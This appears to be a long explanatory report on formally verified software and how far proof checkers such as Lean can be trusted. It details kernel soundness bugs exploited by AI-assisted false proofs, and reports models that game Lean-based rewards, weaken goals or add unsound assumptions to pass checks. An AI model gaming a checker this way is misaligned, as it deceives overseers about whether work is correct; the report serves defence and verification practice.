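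Comparable unverified software has bugs in the parts that proofs would cover. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used distributed systems and found 12 protocol errors, at least one in each system. The original zlib is very mature, but 7ASecurity's security audit still found several integer overflows and a buffer overrun, all of which it rated low risk. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports further findings that were still confidential when the post appeared.

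The largest comparison is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET, Claude took the libraries' existing fuzzing tests and tried to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error. The attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

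These bugs don't give us a failure rate for verified software. People found them by looking for them, with effort ranging from one weekend on lean-zip to eight months on the distributed systems. Searches that find nothing are also less likely to be published. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing their 16 bugs with the 555 they sampled from unverified systems, because those systems are much larger, have many more features and have far more users to report problems. Verified programs also tend to be small and written by unusually careful people, so they might have had fewer bugs than average even without a proof.

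## Can the proof checker itself be wrong or be deceived?

In the summer of 2026, people and AI models found several bugs in Lean's proof kernel, which the equivalence proofs from Trivet and LARK depend on. Still, when verified software fails, the cause is usually its specification or the unproved code around it.

### Why one false theorem is enough

Most of a proof assistant's code helps people and language models write proofs. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that tens of thousands of lines of this code can contain bugs without doing much harm, because the code has to produce a complete proof in a simple format and the proof kernel then checks every step. A bug outside the kernel can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it. Designers therefore try to keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect. HOL Light, a proof assistant with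 a very simple logic, has a kernel of about 500 lines, while Lean's is much larger.

A *soundness bug* lets a proof kernel accept a false statement, and one false statement is enough to prove all the others. Suppose Lean accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by n gives 0 = n for every number n, so all numbers are equal. If a reference program returns 6 and a language model's version returns 7, Lean will accept a proof that the two programs are equivalent.

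A false claim can also get past Lean when the proof kernel works correctly.

| Fault | How the false claim gets through | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the proof kernel | It accepts an invalid step | A second checker without the same bug |
| Bug in compiled code | The proof relies on running a program, and the compiled program doesn't match its definition | A list of the proof's axioms |
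| Added axiom | The author assumes something that Lean doesn't require anyone to prove | A list of the proof's axioms |
| Misleading statement | The theorem is true but doesn't mean what it seems to mean | Comparison with a trusted copy of the theorem |

Lean makes misleading statements easier to write because authors can define their own notation. For example, a file could redefine the equals sign so that "f(x) = g(x)" means only that both sides are numbers. The theorem would look like a claim of equivalence, and its proof would be valid.

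### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The proof kernel normally rejects a definition that refers to a variable nobody has introduced, but it skipped this check for one kind of definition. Exploiting the bug required a malicious *metaprogram*, a program that runs while Lean processes a file. Lean's release notes (2026) play down the danger, because a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

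The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the famous Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's file used no added axioms, and Lean accepted it.

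Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the bug to how Lean's proof kernel handled *inductive types*, which define data by listing the ways to build it. A list, for instance, is either empty or an item followed by another list. When one such type appeared inside another, the kernel worked with a simplified copy that left out any parameter the type's contents never used, so the kernel never checked what the definition supplied for that parameter. Lean's ordinary input checks would have caught the mistake, but a metaprogram could send the definition directly to the kernel.

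Kumar had produced the file with AI assistance. He seems to have meant it partly as a demonstration, since his new company uses Candle, a verified proof checker he helped develop. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour later and released it in version 4.32.2. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists the bug as a medium-severity security vulnerability.

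The file had also passed nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust. Nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but a different bug made it accept what the file put there. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so the file passed only an outdated version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that people found both bugs at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

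Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, responded in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that another might be found tomorrow, but he questions why Lean's proof kernel has built-in rules for inductive types when Isabelle constructs them from simpler principles outside its kernel. If a bug in that outside code produces an invalid result, the kernel should reject it. Isabelle's design requires more work from its developers, while Lean's lets the kernel run recursive functions directly, which can make proofs shorter.

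### More bugs in August

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August 2026, list 12 changes to the proof kernel and related code. Five of these fixed definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Only the Collatz bug and one other affected people who used Comparator, Lean's strictest checking tool.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), from 21 August, describe the fixes:

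- **Remembered equalities.** If the proof kernel had found that A equals B and B equals C, it concluded that A equals C without a separate check. But its equality test doesn't recognise every true equality, so its answer about A and C could depend on earlier questions. A carefully built file could use the changing answers to get an inconsistent definition accepted.
- **Statements mistaken for data.** Lean has different rules for statements and for data such as numbers. The proof kernel sometimes failed to recognise a statement and skipped a restriction that applies to it.
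- **A counter that overflowed.** Lean counts the references to each object in memory so that it knows when to free the object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a file could overflow the 32-bit counter and corrupt the proof kernel's memory.

Nanoda shared the second bug with Lean and accepted a false proof based on it. It rejected the two false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built from the first bug. The third bug didn't affect nanoda because it was in Lean's runtime, as was the array-size overflow that the attack on lean-zip exposed.

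The same release required a newer version of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic on large numbers. Older versions had bugs that could make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and some official builds of Lean had been using one of those versions. People who inspected only Lean's source code would have missed this part of the trusted base.

Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (14 September 2026) stress that all three of Selsam's bugs require a deliberately constructed input. They matter when someone checks proofs from an untrusted source, but ordinary users who write their own proofs are very unlikely to run into them. Since version 4.33.1, Lean has also checked certain definitions that the proof kernel generates, which it previously accepted without checking.

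### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic has announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is 13 million lines long. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a much shorter proof, which Lean marked as checked. The shorter proof was invalid, but the proof kernel was not at fault.

The trick used a function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean lets a proof use the result of running compiled code, so the researchers could prove that the same text was both empty and not empty. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. They found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it within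 five days.

Lean records an extra axiom whenever a proof relies on compiled code. Anyone who listed the axioms behind the supposed proof would have seen one that isn't part of Lean's standard logic. The Collatz file was harder to catch because its list showed no extra axiom.

### From check marks to Comparator

Lean's reference manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. Two blue check marks beside a theorem are enough for everyday work. They confirm that the proof kernel accepted the proof, but they also appear when the proof relies on an unfinished lemma elsewhere.

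The next step is to list the axioms. The list shows unfinished proofs and any assumptions the author added. But some legitimate proofs need compiled code, and a user may want to allow the axioms this creates. Their names depend on the theorem, so the user has to allow a name pattern, and Axiom Math's *verify proof* warns that an attacker can give a malicious axiom a name that fits the pattern.

The tool lean4checker reads the stored proofs in a separate process and runs them through the proof kernel again. This catches a metaprogram that added an unchecked theorem to Lean's records. It doesn't catch a bug in the kernel, because it uses the same kernel. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the Collatz bug to prove that 0 = 1, and Lean's own recheck accepted the result.

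Comparator is meant for proofs whose authors may be trying to cheat. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the user first writes the theorem in a trusted file. The tool then works in four steps:

1. It builds the submitted proof in a *sandbox*, which limits what the author's metaprograms can do to the computer.
2. It exports the proof as plain data.
3. It checks that the theorem and every definition used in it match the trusted file, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
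4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's proof kernel and, if the user chooses, through nanoda as well.

This protects the user from redefined symbols and from most metaprogram attacks. It doesn't check whether the trusted theorem matches what the user intended. A human also has to do extra checking when the submitter must supply a definition. Suppose the submitter must decide whether a conjecture is true by answering "true" or "false" and proving that the answer is equivalent to the conjecture. The submitter could instead give the conjecture itself as the answer and prove that it is equivalent to itself.

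The Collatz bug worked even against Comparator. A malicious file could get past nanoda too, if the user had an old version.

### Thirty-six checkers and 97 bad proofs

A second checker helps most when its bugs are different from the first's, because an attacker must then find a bug in each checker and write one file that exploits both. The Collatz file exploited both, so two checkers are not a guarantee, but the second still makes the attack much harder.

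Checkers often share bugs because their developers have no complete, separate specification of Lean's logic to follow. Breitner (2026) said in *Lean Kernel Arena* that there was little to rely on beyond the official proof kernel. Another checker, lean4lean, is derived directly from that kernel. According to its Lean Kernel Arena page, it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs, and it did share the Collatz bug.

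The Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner launched in January 2026, runs many checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. It had five checkers in February and 36 entries by late November, though some are variants of one another. The entries are written in languages as varied as Rust, Haskell, COBOL and x86 assembly. According to the arena, the official proof kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof.

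A perfect score covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody has written a test for. Another 30 tests in the Arena have no expected answer, because either accepting or rejecting the proof would be reasonable.

Running a second checker needn't take long. The official proof kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library, while the fastest checker took 63 seconds. For a typical equivalence proof, the extra time should be negligible.

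### Checkers with a proof of their own

Researchers can also try to prove a checker correct. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) wrote a checker in Lean and proved parts of it correct against a mathematical description of Lean's logic. It can check all of mathlib and takes 20 to 50% longer than the official proof kernel. However, the proof doesn't yet cover the most complicated inductive types, where the Collatz bug was.

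Candle, a version of HOL Light built with CakeML, goes further, for a simpler logic. Its developers proved that every theorem it accepts is true in HOL Light's logic. The proof extends to the machine code that runs, so it would rule out both the logical mistakes and the memory corruption found in Lean. But Candle can't check Lean proofs, so a project that already depends on Lean would need them translated or new ones written for HOL Light, which is a lot of work.

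Even a verified checker has a trusted base. Candle's developers wrote their proof in HOL4, so users have to trust HOL4's proof kernel. They also have to trust the hardware and the proof's model of the processor. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a full proof that a checker for such a logic never accepts a contradiction must assume something the logic can't prove.

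### Solvers that leave no proof to check

Validators based on SMT solvers usually have a weaker safeguard. Alive2 accepts an answer of "unsatisfiable" from Z3 without a proof that a smaller program could check, although users can test a counterexample from Z3 by running both programs on it and seeing whether they differ. Z3 has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, far more than any proof kernel, and it has had soundness bugs too.

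Some solvers can record their reasoning. Suppose a formula requires all three of these conditions:

- a or b
- not a, or b
- not b

The first two conditions imply b, because b must hold whether a is true or false. This contradicts the third, so the formula can't be true. The solver may search for a long time to find such steps, but a simple program can check each one quickly.

Lean's bv_decide, which proves facts about fixed-size numbers, uses this method. An outside solver does the search and records its steps, which a checker proved correct in Lean then checks. For speed, Lean runs that checker as compiled code, so the compiler must also be trusted, and an extra axiom appears in the proof's list of axioms. Comparator and lean4checker can't recheck such proofs because they lack access to the compiler. Lean's manual still describes bv_decide as generally trustworthy, since the additional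 code is fixed and Lean's developers have vetted it.

Making a full SMT solver record every step is harder because the solver also simplifies formulas about arithmetic, arrays and functions, and each simplification needs its own justification.

Alive2 has one advantage over an ordinary Lean build, which is that it reads a language model's code only as data, whereas a Lean file can run metaprograms on the user's computer. Comparator narrows this gap by moving the proof out of the sandbox as data. If someone finds a bug in Lean's proof kernel, users can check a stored proof again with the corrected kernel. With Alive2, they have to solve the original query again, preferably with a different solver.

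### When a model searches for acceptance

An honest programmer is unlikely to hit an obscure soundness bug by accident. A system that tries many proofs and keeps whatever passes is more likely to hit one. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million bad proofs. Someone who submits ten bad proofs has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having one accepted, while a system that submits 100 million should get about 100 accepted, even if it has no information about the bug.

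Training can make this worse. Lean is attractive for training language models because it can grade their proofs automatically, but a model is then rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof, even if the statement is false. A model that finds a soundness bug can earn the reward for any statement, and training would reinforce exploiting the bug. De Moura expects more such attacks, commenting on the Collatz bug that "this is going to keep happening" (quoted by Brossard).

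Two specialists have bet $256 on whether such an attack will fool experts. The one who expects it to wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and they must need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw, which can be a subtle mistake in the theorem or a bug in Lean.

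He has worked with formal methods for about eight years and has experience in computer security. He thinks companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, and that such training reliably produces models that cheat. He suspects this may already have happened, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found its soundness bugs by looking for them or by noticing a model using them to cheat. Security work has also taught him not to assume that anyone can list all possible attacks in advance.

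His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would spot a false proof quickly. They can inspect it in many ways, and an attack that gets past the proof kernel will often fail elsewhere. For example, Lean reports an error if the bad definition from the Collatz file is written as ordinary source code. Most attacks also need unusual commands that a text search can find. His main worry is a small attack hidden in a huge proof, since language models can produce 100 million lines.

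The Collatz file supports him so far, since Gopinathan traced the bug within three days even though the file had passed two checkers. But the bet concerns a proof that attracts expert attention. A company that uses Lean to check thousands of routine code changes would have no expert reading each proof, and might deploy the code minutes after the checker accepts the proof.

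## What do people still have to read?

Since the 1990s, chip designers have accepted machine-written circuits that no one has read, because a checker approved them. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have begun to do something similar with compiled code, and Amazon and Microsoft now ship verified code. People in all these fields still have to read something, but it is usually much shorter than what the machine produced.

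### Chip design

Engineers describe a chip in a language such as Verilog, mostly by stating what each register should hold after the next clock tick. A synthesis program turns this description into a *netlist*, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. A netlist can have many millions of gates. Engineers used to check netlists by simulating them on test inputs, which was slow and covered few cases. Large chip makers such as IBM then built equivalence checkers for their own use. Commercial tools followed in the 1990s, and equivalence checking was routine by about 2000.

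The checker pairs each register in the netlist with one in the description, largely by name, and cuts both circuits at the registers, leaving only logic with no loops or memory between the cuts. For each pair, a solver looks for inputs on which the two pieces of logic produce different outputs. If there are none, and both circuits start in the same state, they match at every clock tick.

For example, suppose the description says that an output is a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. The synthesis program might build this from NAND gates, which return 0 only if both inputs are 1:

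NAND(NAND(s, a), NAND(not s, b))

The solver finds no difference. If the netlist lacked the "not", the solver could return the inputs s = 0 and b = 1, for which the description gives 1 and the netlist gives 0.

Two circuits for the same function usually also have matching values on many internal wires. The checker proves these matches first and uses them in later proofs, so the solver seldom has to handle a large block at once. This works because synthesis mostly keeps the registers where they were. Some optimisations move registers to shorten the slowest path, and engineers then need a record of the changes or a check that takes more computation.

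The check assumes that the description is right and that the models of the gates match the real gates. Engineers still review and simulate the description, which takes up a large part of a chip project. They use separate tools to confirm that signals arrive in time, and they test finished chips for manufacturing faults.

### Compiled code in aircraft and reactors

Flight-control software falls under level A, the strictest level of the avionics standard DO-178. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues describe in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* how Airbus met its requirements with an ordinary compiler. Engineers draw the control laws as diagrams made of standard symbols, such as additions and filters. A code generator turns each symbol into a fixed piece of C, and the compiler then translates the C.

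The rules required engineers to trace the compiled code back to the design and show that the compiler had not added untested code, such as array checks. They also had to show through testing that each condition in a decision could change the outcome by itself. For "if a and b", this takes three tests, one with both true, one with only a true, and one with only b true.

Airbus treated the compiler as a black box and turned off its optimisations, so each symbol in a diagram compiled to one of a few known patterns of instructions. Engineers could verify each pattern once, which was much less work than verifying the code for every diagram after every compilation.

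CompCert's proof made optimisation possible, but its theorem covers only a program's input and output, while Airbus checks individual symbols. The researchers therefore added *annotations* to CompCert. In the proof, an annotation counts as printing the values of chosen variables, so CompCert has to preserve those values and the order of the annotations. In the compiled code, an annotation is only a comment that gives each variable's location. In one example, two copies of a symbol compile to different instructions because the second reuses a result from the first. Both comments still correctly place the variable i in register 3, and a timing analyser can combine this with the programmer's note that i lies between 0 and 9.

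AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* reports that CompCert was qualified in early 2026 for a computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, says this was the first time a developer of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler. The credit lets proofs about the source code replace some tests of the compiled code. AbsInt doesn't say how much work this saves.

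The nuclear industry moved earlier, when the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert in 2017 under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear software, according to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues describe the experience in *CompCert* (2018). MTU had previously relied on a commercial compiler with a good record in use, as AbsInt's *User story* explains. Its programmers also kept to a simple subset of C, with mostly integer arithmetic and few type conversions, so that the compiler was unlikely to behave unexpectedly.

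CompCert covers only the step from C to assembly, so somebody still has to check the C code, or the generator that wrote it, against the design.

### SymCrypt's specifications, code and proofs

Microsoft is moving parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, from C to Rust and proving the Rust code correct. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, and AI agents then write proofs that the Lean translation matches the published standard. The table gives line counts for some of the algorithms and for the whole project.

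| Component | Text of the standard | Specification in Lean | Rust code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| AES-GCM | 6,978 | 205 | 3,194 | 21,815 |
| ML-DSA | 4,192 | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |
| Whole project | 25,729 | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

The specification is about a sixth as long as the code. Reviewers can compare it with the standard line by line, because it keeps the standard's loops even where Lean allows something simpler. They can also run it on official test cases. They need to read the main theorems too, but not the proofs or the rest of the 51,688 lines of lemmas and other supporting statements.

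The ratio overstates the saving. Fast cryptographic code uses special processor instructions, which the project models in 1,957 of the Rust lines and 406 of the specification lines. Those Rust lines never run in the product, but people have to check the models against the chip makers' manuals. Including the models, people have to review about 4,800 lines, plus the main theorems, for about 14,700 lines of working code. The models can serve many algorithms, though, much like LARK's model of a GPU.

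A function from FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme, shows why the specification can be easier to review than the code. The function should return 255 if two lists of 16-bit numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. To avoid a timing leak, the code has no branches. It combines all the differences into one number, subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the last 8 bits.

The code shifts by 8 bits when it should shift by 16. If the combined difference is 65,281, subtracting 1 gives 65,280, and shifting that by 8 bits gives 255, so the function reports that two different lists are equal. A reviewer could easily miss the wrong shift. The theorem requires only that the result be 255 if a = b and 0 otherwise, and the faulty code can't satisfy it.

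In the 2009 version of CompCert, the semantics that people had to read was about 70% as long as the compiler's algorithms. seL4 took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for every line of C, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). SymCrypt has about 7.5 lines of proof per line of Rust, and Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line. Verifying one layer of ML-KEM initially took them about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm, followed by a few days of human review.

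### What stays outside the proof

Most of SymCrypt is still in C and assembly. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* says that the first release of proofs covers the SHA-3 and ML-KEM code in test versions of Windows. That code is about 4,100 lines of Rust. Many of the other verified algorithms are still experimental.

Even for this code, users have to trust the Rust compiler, Aeneas and some assumptions about Rust's standard library. The proofs also don't cover the interface to C or timing leaks, which Microsoft looks for with separate tests on the compiled code. As with seL4's list of assumptions, somebody has to read these exclusions to know what "verified" means here.

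Slides by Amazon Web Services (2026) reduce such a review to three questions: whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the formal models match the real systems, and whether the proof tools are sound. Amazon addresses the second question differently across its projects.

SampCert generates random noise for AWS Clean Rooms, a service for analysing data that several companies have pooled. The noise is meant to provide *differential privacy*, a guarantee that published statistics reveal very little about any one person. The guarantee holds only if the noise has the right distribution, and an attack on earlier software broke it by exploiting floating-point rounding. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, according to Lean's June 2026 slides. A custom program extracts the deployed code from Lean, so people have to trust that program but not Lean's compiler.

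The proofs for Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, apply less directly to the product. Its developers proved theorems about a Lean model that is about a tenth the size of the Rust code, according to slides by de Moura. They compare the model with the Rust code on about 100 million random tests every night, so confidence that the theorems hold for the product depends on how good those tests are.

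A bug in the Monad blockchain shows how code can fail to match a verified model. Monad accepts transactions before it runs them, and its developers at Category Labs had proved that, in a model, every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs. They were then developing two features of the actual code at the same time. One changed what the program had to record when it read an account balance, but the other still read balances the old way. A computer on the test network crashed when a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The developers fixed the bug before launch and later proved that the C++ function matches the model.

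### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of the code. Category Labs proved that an earlier, simplified version of Monad's parallel execution gives the same results as running transactions one at a time, but the proof doesn't cover changes since February 2025. Amazon avoids this problem with Cedar by releasing a version only when the model, proofs and tests are current.

At Microsoft, engineers regenerate the Lean version of the code after a change and run the proofs again. If a proof fails, either it needs repair or the change introduced a mistake. Agents do much of the repair work, but they are not allowed to edit specifications, axioms or the code itself without human approval. Ho and colleagues found that models still try to get proofs accepted by weakening the goal or adding unsound assumptions, so people have to review the main theorem statements.

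The tools also change, and Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, had trouble combining ones that needed different versions of Lean. People still had to find the loop invariants in their project, but in Microsoft's project a few months later, agents wrote them. In both projects, people remained responsible for the specifications and for deciding what to assume without proof.

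### The dispute over code review

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, argues that few companies have verified their software because, for most systems, proofs cost more than the bugs they would have prevented. He expects language models to reverse this. Developers could then ask for a proof along with the code and stop reading the code, just as they no longer read compiled machine code. He concedes that people would still need expertise to get the specification right, but thinks this is far easier than writing the proof. He considered it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. That was too optimistic, given the bugs found in Lean in 2026.

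De Moura expects specification to become the main work of software engineers. He suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification and having an AI prove a fast version equivalent to it. Reviewers would then only have to read ordinary code.

Many programmers doubt that this applies to their work. In a Hacker News discussion started by evakhoury (2025), *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, the commenter QuadrupleA lists everyday problems that a proof wouldn't solve: customers don't know what they want, outside services change, and screens confuse people. QuadrupleA accepts that proof suits mathematical tasks.

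One reply is that a program doesn't need a complete specification to benefit from a proof. Monad's developers began with a single property, that accepted transactions can pay their fees. But a blockchain that accepted no transactions would also satisfy that property. An internal review later found that Monad was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily, which the proven property allowed. The developers have worked out a property that would have ruled this out, but only after the review showed them the problem. For software whose requirements change every week, the critics seem to be right that people will still have to examine most of what it does.

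Another commenter in evakhoury's thread, joegibbs, objects that fewer people can read a formal specification than can write the code. Microsoft addresses this with web pages that show each function's conditions and guarantees, so developers don't have to open Lean. Category Labs advises engineers to learn enough Lean or Rocq to judge a theorem statement, which takes much less training than writing proofs. De Moura suggests AI could explain specifications in plain English. That is riskier because the AI can misread them, as Grok 4 did with the museum specification.

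De Moura also claims that verified components fit together safely, because each has a proof against a shared specification. A commenter in a Lobsters discussion of the essay calls this a mistake. The claim is sound if each component guarantees everything the next one assumes and nothing outside the specifications matters. Ho and colleagues met these conditions for a complete encryption scheme built from their verified algorithms. The conditions are harder to meet when components share a processor, a network or a database that the specifications leave out.

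People also read code so they can change it later. Ho and colleagues report that engineers distrust code generated by verification tools because their teams will have to own and maintain it. This is one reason Microsoft verifies Rust that its engineers wrote in the usual way. De Moura also worries that engineers will stop understanding their systems, but he thinks writing specifications would force them to think about design, as writing code once did. Experience at Category Labs gives this some support. Work on the proofs there led to a simpler design with proofs less than half as long. The company hasn't adopted that design, partly because the idea came after the security audits.

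Accountability is harder to delegate. De Moura notes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements, and argues that publishing it would let outsiders examine those judgements. That would be better than leaving the rules in code, where they are hard to find. A proof could show that a medical device follows its dosage rule, but a person would still have to justify the rule.

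### Who notices a wrong specification?

The evidence on how well people spot wrong specifications is limited and mixed. The annotators in Silva and colleagues' study missed many weak specifications, while the researcher who reviewed Wang and colleagues' problems caught nearly all the known errors. We can't infer from either result how well ordinary programmers would review several specifications in a short time.

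Category Labs' trials suggest that whether an AI model finds a flaw depends partly on how it is asked. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a flaw in a design document when asked to review it, but found it when asked to prove the design correct. By June, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaw by review alone. Opus 4.8 still missed the balance bug when it had only the C++ code and the design document. When it was also given a formal specification of the function, it first produced a bogus proof sketch, then found the bug when asked for a counterexample. These were a handful of trials by one company, and each depended on a correct statement of what the system should do.

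Simple checks can catch some errors that reading misses. Symbolic Software points out that in ML-KEM, a compressed zero should always expand to zero. A reviewer who tried zero with one-bit numbers would have found the rounding mistake in libcrux's specification without understanding the rest of the formula.
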